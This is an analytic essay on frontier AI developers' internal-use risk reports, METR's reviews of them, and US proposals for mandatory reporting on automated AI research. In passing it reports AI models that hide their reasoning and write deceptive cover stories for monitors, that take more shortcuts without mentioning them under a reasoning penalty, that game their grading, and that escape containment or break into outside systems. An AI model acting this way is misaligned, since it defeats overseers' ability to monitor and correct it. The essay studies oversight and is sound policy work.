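METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic began giving METR that month. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but it made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

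The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Anyone relying on the rating loses that reassurance as models become more capable, whereas good safeguards might have kept working for longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The second criticism is serious because readers learn very little from a verdict of "low" if the developer would have reached it even when the risk was high. METR could still agree with Anthropic's verdict because it had its own view of what current models can do.

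The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold details of what its monitoring misses, but those details are the evidence readers most need to judge whether the safeguards would work.

### The missing detail about research speed

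Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research also omitted the company's central estimate, a factor of just under two, which appeared in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

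The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR spent eleven weeks on a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

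METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A company could therefore use the same evidence to report either that the pace of progress had roughly doubled or that AI had not yet doubled it. A reporting rule that used "doubling" as a threshold would have to specify whether it meant the total acceleration or only the part due to AI.

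In both cases the private version was less reassuring than the public one. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and Anthropic may also have withheld details that would have made it look better. But these two cases are a reason not to assume that redactions leave a reader's overall impression unchanged.

### An earlier review that relied on a public model

METR had given a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's previous risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research, which argued, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

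If METR had relied only on the evidence in that report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because Opus 4.6 had been on the market since then, METR had tested it, and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in any important field.

There is no such second source of evidence for Model 2, because outsiders can test it only if Anthropic lets them. A weak report is therefore a bigger problem for an unreleased model than for a public one.

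### OpenAI's and Google's accounts

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment of its offline training runs. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

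This is mostly an account of procedures, whereas Anthropic's report argues for a conclusion about risk. Procedures are easier to check, since an auditor could test whether training is offline but could not test in the same way whether severe misalignment is "very unlikely". But a reader who knows the procedures still doesn't know how much danger remains.

OpenAI also wants to write arguments like Anthropic's. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. These documents could improve OpenAI's own decisions, but outsiders would learn from them only if OpenAI published them.

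OpenAI has also warned the public about a model before releasing it. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a single model's training, safeguards for users, tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders, with a section on monitoring and controlling the AI. A report organised around one model suits a product better than internal use, where a company may have several models and variants working together.

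Google's most useful disclosure, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, an apparent improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This closely resembles a paper reduction at a factory, except that the model, not the company, made the figures look better. If Google had reported only the shortcuts its models openly discussed, readers would have thought the training had worked much better than it had. Anthropic disclosed a similar error in August, but other developers can see from Google's figures how much harm such an error can do.

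| | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, November | Google, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest internal model | Model 2, compared with Mythos 5 | An unnamed research model appears in the account of the September pause | The report is about Gemini 4 Argon |
| Use in AI research | "Heavily used"; research faster, but not twice as fast | Extent unclear | Extent unclear |
| Monitoring | Long appendix on internal use, including limitations; some examples withheld | Monitoring of training and of staff use | Section on monitoring and control |
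| Incidents | Break-ins during tests, training errors, unmonitored agents, missing filters | Research model gained internet access | Penalty accidentally applied to written reasoning |
| Approval of internal use | Describes a review before internal deployment | Requires a review before staff use | Unclear |

These differences make ranking the companies risky. Anthropic listed the most incidents, but it also wrote the longest account of its internal use, and a company that looks harder for lapses will find more of them. Google's testers found that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when they tempted it to, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts don't contain the same test, so this result doesn't show whether Google's model is safer than theirs.

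METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four took part voluntarily, so competition does not rule out a common assessment.

### What people told Axios

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI gave Axios a more worrying account in November. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models were hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

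Some of this seems to contradict Anthropic's August report. Anthropic judged Model 2 only slightly more capable than Mythos 5, while the sources described unreleased models as far more powerful than anything on the market. Anthropic also thought strong covert capabilities unlikely, but a model that invents a cover story is at least trying to deceive its overseers.

Both accounts may have been accurate when they appeared, because Anthropic described the models it had on 15 July and Axios published its story more than four months later. If the sources are right, the claim that most of Anthropic's argument depended on became much weaker in that time. A company that reports every three to six months can easily have a much stronger model before its next report.

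The Axios story is not strong evidence about any particular model. The sources are anonymous, worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist, and it is often unclear which company's models a source meant. The article also gives no figures for how often the models deceived anyone. Still, the public learned from it that many of the people closest to these models were worried about them, which the companies' formal documents had not made clear.

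In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. According to the sources, people at both companies had discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but outsiders would depend even more on what the companies reported.

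### What makes a voluntary report useful

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies should publish much more of their evidence. She has found that researchers at AI companies read rivals' reports to learn how those rivals train and monitor models, but the reports rarely contain enough detail to copy their methods. Talking privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult, so published reports are the main way for good practices to spread. Tomar found the same kind of benchmarking among factories, though AI companies would copy methods as well as compare totals.

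Evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators. If METR published only a verdict, readers would struggle to tell a careful review from a careless or overly friendly one. Its October review is more useful than a simple endorsement because it gives METR's reasons for agreeing, which were less reassuring than the verdict.

Voluntary reports also depend on the company remaining willing to publish them. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Dario Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also pointed to Anthropic's extensive reports and its support for SB 53 as sacrifices it had made for safety.

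Anthropic has published embarrassing facts that no known law required it to disclose. But if Calvin is right about what Anthropic's framework contains, the company could publish a much shorter account of its internal models next time without breaking a promise that California can enforce.

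## Proposals for mandatory reports on automated AI research

Companies can stop publishing voluntary reports at any time, so several groups want the law to require reports on internal AI use, and on automated AI research in particular. The most complete proposal would require developers to report to the US government every quarter how much of their research computing runs without people in charge. A company could lower the reported figure by relabelling the work, though a log of what started each job would probably reveal the relabelling. As of early December 2026, Congress had apparently not passed such a requirement, and a draft under discussion in the Senate would override the state laws that already require some reports.

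### The August 2026 blueprint

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026, soon after the summer's incidents with unreleased models. The proposal's three parts are minimum federal safety standards, government examination of developers, and confidential reports on automated AI research. Rocco says in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* that the incidents highlighted a gap in federal oversight.

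The blueprint's rules would apply to a developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. California's law uses a revenue threshold instead of a spending threshold. A spending threshold suits internal use better, because a company that kept its best models for its own research might earn little from customers. The blueprint also includes internal use in its definition of "deployment", while California's law does not.

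Automated research is one of five risks that every developer's safety framework would have to address, and the only one with its own reporting programme. The group gives three reasons for treating it separately. First, faster research could speed up all the other dangers and might outpace the government's updates to its standards. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so a reporting system will be harder to set up later. Third, experts disagree about whether automating research will lead to runaway acceleration or stall, and companies hold most of the evidence.

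The third reason holds even if the reports never change a company's conduct, because governments need the evidence to decide what else to do. IFP, a think tank, found empirical evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how much such automation would speed up AI development or what risks it would bring.

### Quarterly filings and four-day notices

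The blueprint bases its timetable on US securities law. Publicly traded companies file a 10-Q report after each of the first three quarters of the year, and an 8-K within four business days of certain important events. An AI developer would file a report every quarter, and would report any material shift in how far it has automated its research within four business days of discovering it.

The blueprint does not define a material shift, and leaves measurement rules to the regulator. Anthropic's published figures show why the definition would matter. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The share had been below 1% in February, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026). If it rose gradually over those six months, there was no obvious day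 on which the four-day clock should have started. The regulator could set a numerical trigger, such as a rise of ten percentage points since the last filing, although companies would then have a reason to keep the increase just below it.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that the blueprint's filings would be confidential. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that standard AI disclosures could build trust, just as standard financial disclosures helped to build strong securities markets. But anyone can read a 10-Q, and an investor who dislikes it can sell the same day. The blueprint's filings would copy the form of securities reports but have far fewer readers.

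### What developers would have to measure

The main figure is the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each of four categories of research. A developer could supplement this figure with its own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced. Putting computing power first is sound, because an auditor can check computing records much more easily than a guess about what people would otherwise have done.

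Each filing would also describe human review, including the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. The blueprint's test of meaningful oversight asks:

- whether people can and do step in before the AI's work feeds into the rest of the research;
- whether the volume and speed of that work still let a supervisor properly assess each separate action;
- whether the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
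- whether the review procedures keep people in real control of the AI's decisions.

Anthropic might already fail the second condition. About 30,000 of its agents work on research and engineering at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions in August. If each decision counted as a separate action and took ten seconds to review, checking them all would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for some 17,000 full-time reviewers.

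Anthropic instead monitors the agents automatically. 吕 reports that the monitoring blocked about 0.002% of August's decisions, or roughly 20,000, before they took effect. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most serious went to human reviewers. People don't assess every action under this arrangement, though it may be a sensible use of their time. A regulator would have to either accept automated monitoring as part of meaningful oversight or find that a leading developer lacks such oversight.

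### Who would read the filings, and what they could do

The regulator would keep the filings confidential, and trade secrets in them would be exempt from public records requests. Companies would publish summaries only for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish a yearly report on the whole industry.

Confidential reports achieve little if no one who can act on them reads them, and the blueprint goes much further than California to address this. Government teams would test the models, and a standing team would examine each developer's safety practices, much as Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest US banks. If a filing raised doubts, the regulator could examine the company's internal records or send an accredited private firm to do it.

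These private firms could later take over some routine checks in stages. At first, government examiners would do all the checks. Then each developer would be checked by both a government examiner and a private firm it had chosen. In the last stage, two private firms would check each developer, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, and the government would still do some of the work. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. Like the central pool in Gujarat, this would weaken the link between giving a lenient audit and winning the next contract.

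In an emergency, senior officials could also order a company to stop developing a model or using it internally. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. It is uncertain whether the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July would have met that standard, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

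The blueprint would protect a developer that finds and corrects an error in its filings in good faith, and would never penalise a developer just for making a truthful disclosure. This removes one reason to leave old mistakes uncorrected. The protection for corrections probably needs a deadline, because a company could otherwise file a low figure and correct it only if someone noticed. The blueprint's penalties cover only knowingly false statements and missing records, whereas California's ban on false statements can also cover careless ones.

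### The October proposal

In late October the group followed the blueprint with a proposal that would require major developers to reveal whether and how extensively they use their own technology to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). That duty was already in the August blueprint, but the government had changed since then. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, connects the proposal with a new federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which is shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

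The task force first met on 16 October and has 120 days to do its work. One of its three committees deals with reporting and response. Clayton has said its recommendations on responsible AI development will come "soon" but would not commit to a date, according to 杨 in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*.

### Two other formats for a report

Two groups of researchers proposed contents for such reports in April 2026. Charnock and colleagues list questions for developers to answer in four categories.

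- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and where they are much stronger.
- Usage: which tasks the models do, how long they work unsteered, and how much of their work people review.
- Safety mitigations: which safeguards apply, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

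One proposal would put four questions first because the answers are useful and providing them places little burden on companies. Three ask companies to describe how the capabilities of their internal models differ from those of public ones, what safeguards apply, and which worrying behaviours they watch for. The fourth asks what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This may be a better safety measure than the share of computing power, because an agent that rewrites ten lines of training code uses almost no computing power, but those lines could affect everything the next model learns.

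Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend a safety case with six parts, covering means, motive and opportunity for both a misbehaving model and a malicious insider. For a model, evidence about means might come from tests of whether it can get past a monitor, and evidence about opportunity from a list of the systems it can change. Serious harm requires all three, so a developer could in principle argue that its model is safe by ruling out any one.

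The three factors are not independent, though. Suppose a developer estimates a 50% chance that its model has the means to do serious harm, a 10% chance that it has a motive and a 20% chance that it has an opportunity. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that it has all three. But a model with the means to sabotage research is probably also better at hiding a motive and creating opportunities for itself, so the true figure could be several times as high.

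| | The blueprint | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | How much research runs autonomously, and how people oversee it | Answers about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| When it is due | Every quarter, and four business days after a material shift | Every 90 days or at any significant change, whichever is sooner | When a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use |
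| What the public sees | A summary for one category, and industry totals | A high-level report, redacted where necessary | A summary, mostly without the evidence on insiders |

A regulator could use all three, since each provides different information. The blueprint's figures would show how fast research is becoming automated but very little about whether the models are safe. Delaney and colleagues' format addresses safety directly, but two companies could write equally persuasive arguments about very different risks. Standard figures would at least let officials compare companies.

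### An example filing

Suppose a developer used 100 million chip-hours for research between July and September. A chip-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. The numbers below are invented, and so are the names of the first three categories.

| Category | Total (million chip-hours) | Autonomous (million chip-hours) | Autonomous share | Autonomous outputs a person examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
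| Writing and testing training code | 10 | 6 | 60% | 20% |
| Running experiments | 50 | 20 | 40% | 5% |
| Generating training data | 30 | 24 | 80% | 1% |
| Safety, evaluation and oversight | 10 | 3 | 30% | 15% |
| All research | 100 | 53 | 53% | – |

An official who read this filing would probably ask about the training data first, because AI produces most of it and people check almost none of it. The official might also ask about the code, because a single bad change could matter a great deal even though AI spends few hours working on it autonomously. The public would see only a summary of the fourth category, in which the company looks most cautious.

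### How relabelling would lower the figure

In the example, the company's agents choose and start the experiments. Suppose that from October an employee approves each morning's list of 400 experiments with one click, and the company reclassifies 15 million of the 20 million autonomous chip-hours as "human-directed". The autonomous share of experiments falls from 40% to 10%, and the share for all research falls from 53% to 38%, even though the same agents are doing the same work.

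Anthropic sorts its own research by how much of the work AI does, on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the fourth level, people and AI collaborate. At the fifth, which Anthropic calls AI-led, a person sets a broad goal, Claude does most of the work, and people supervise and make the final decisions. The 26% figure counts only work that has reached the fifth level, while more than 90% has reached at least the fourth. Anthropic admits that the boundary between the two levels is subjective, so a company could redraw it and report a very different figure for the same work without necessarily lying.

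A strict definition of an autonomous job would help. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss the related problem of how to define the computing that makes AI more capable. They want a definition that still works if companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to escape it, and would rather count too much than too little. Applied here, that approach would count a job as autonomous unless a person had chosen that particular job.

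A log of what started each job would expose the relabelling. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing and note which agent, if any, launched each research job. In the example, 45 million chip-hours of experiments are now labelled "human-directed", and the log would show that agents had started a third of them. If an auditor picked ten of these jobs at random, weighting each by the computing it used, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one that an agent had started.

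A company could get around this check by letting agents start jobs from an employee's account, so that the log named a person. But Dean and Larsen would also require the agents' session logs to list the jobs each session launched, so the company would have to falsify two records that should match. The approval times would also help reveal the relabelling, since nobody can assess 400 experiments in one second.

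The company could also dilute the share, as water utilities did with extra samples. If its staff personally started a training run that used another 100 million chip-hours, the autonomous share would halve to 26.5%, although the number of autonomous chip-hours would not change.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. Two of the tricks that worry them most, misclassifying work and using computers that the company's logs don't cover, would not require anyone to lie outright. They think further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. Nobody seems to have tried this at an AI company, so the figure is an estimate.

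### Objections to the reports

AI companies have real secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that competitors could learn from a report about a new training run well before release, or about a use of AI that nobody else had thought of. They suggest publishing some facts after a short delay, and giving percentages instead of amounts. Most of the blueprint's figures would never become public. Anthropic has also published some figures of this kind voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI-led research, the oversight of the company's agents and the allocation of its computing power. Trade secrets are therefore a good reason to keep many details from the public, but a weak reason to keep the basic figures from the government.

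A government office that held every leading developer's filings would be an attractive target for spies. The blueprint would protect the filings with security controls that match their sensitivity, but governments do lose secrets. Collecting less would be a better defence. The most sensitive details could stay at the company, as reduction plans stay at the plant in Massachusetts. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

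Publishing figures might also speed up a race between AI companies, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues propose that some computing figures go only to regulators or auditors. There is little evidence yet on how rivals react, though 吕 expects Anthropic's figures to put pressure on other companies to publish theirs.

The same article quotes Google DeepMind's chief strategist as saying that the prospect of AI improving itself is becoming a central reason to invest in AI. If so, a company raising money may want its published automation figure to look high, even if it would prefer regulators to see a low one. An auditor who checked only for understatement would miss any exaggeration.

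Writing reports also takes time from people who could be making models safer. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate how much effort reporting would take, but expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide how to count their work. Later reports could reuse material that the company already prepares. Charnock and colleagues also cite a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues that a report's length should depend on how much the risk has grown, so a company whose models had barely changed could mostly confirm its last report.

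Companies may avoid looking for weaknesses they would have to report, as Pfaff and Sanchirico's work on environmental violations suggests. This problem is more serious than the cost. The blueprint's protection for truthful disclosures addresses part of it, but an examiner could still demand an expensive change once a weakness is known.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because others could later use the written record against them. That seems too optimistic, given how little a false summary is likely to cost a company in California.

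The last objection is that reports change little without binding standards, and the blueprint's sponsor largely agrees. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set those standards, and they wanted models to be independently examined before both internal and external deployment.

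Evidence from older rules only partly supports this objection. Refineries' toxic releases fell most in states that set targets, but factories cut their greenhouse gas emissions after publication alone. The objection is stronger for confidential filings about AI, because rivals can't read them and they concern a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any rule to slow AI research, except switching off the chips, requires verified reports on how companies use their computing power. Without them, a company could do forbidden research on computers that nobody was monitoring. The argument is a good reason to start the reports before anyone has agreed on a limit, though it doesn't show that reports alone reduce risk.

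### Where federal law stood in December 2026

No federal law required developers to report regularly on internal use. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that binding safeguards stalled in Congress in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September, but it was voluntary.

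Several competing bills and drafts were still under discussion, and it is unclear how far most of them cover internal use.

| Proposal | What it would do | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford | Have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies | Unclear |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Create a duty to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block releases, and override state AI laws | Unclear; the power to block concerns releases |
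| FRONTIER Act by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Regulate frontier AI | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act, a draft from June | Require published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Possibly, through the frameworks |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, from March | Give consumers and the commission information on training data and capabilities | Probably not |

*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that four senators, two from each party, introduced a disclosure bill on 24 September. The bill could help with internal use only if it requires disclosure about models that a company has not released. The March bill is unlikely to cover such models, because the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) describes it as a way to inform consumers, and unreleased models have no consumers.

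DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft that uses several terms from California's SB 53, such as "frontier AI framework", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". Developers would report those incidents to the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also license outside verifiers. If the draft also used California's definitions, its frameworks would cover internal use, but few incidents inside a company would qualify for a report.

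The draft bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar could have the largest effect on internal use, even if it never mentions internal use. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. A power to block a model's release would not stop a company from using that model for its own research. It would also give the company a reason to keep a risky model internal, where the government would know less about it.

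Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, matters here because only state laws require regular reports on internal AI use in the United States. If Congress required reports on released models only and overrode every state law on AI safety, California's internal-use summaries would end, and New York's and Illinois's might never begin. Under the blueprint, complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well, so the states' internal-use summaries would survive a federal law about releases.

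Neither of the two most prominent texts seemed close to becoming law in the autumn. Thune and Klobuchar appeared far from a deal in early October, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Some Democrats feared that Republicans would still try to push through the draft or the FRONTIER Act in the weeks after the November election. Other plans were also emerging. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
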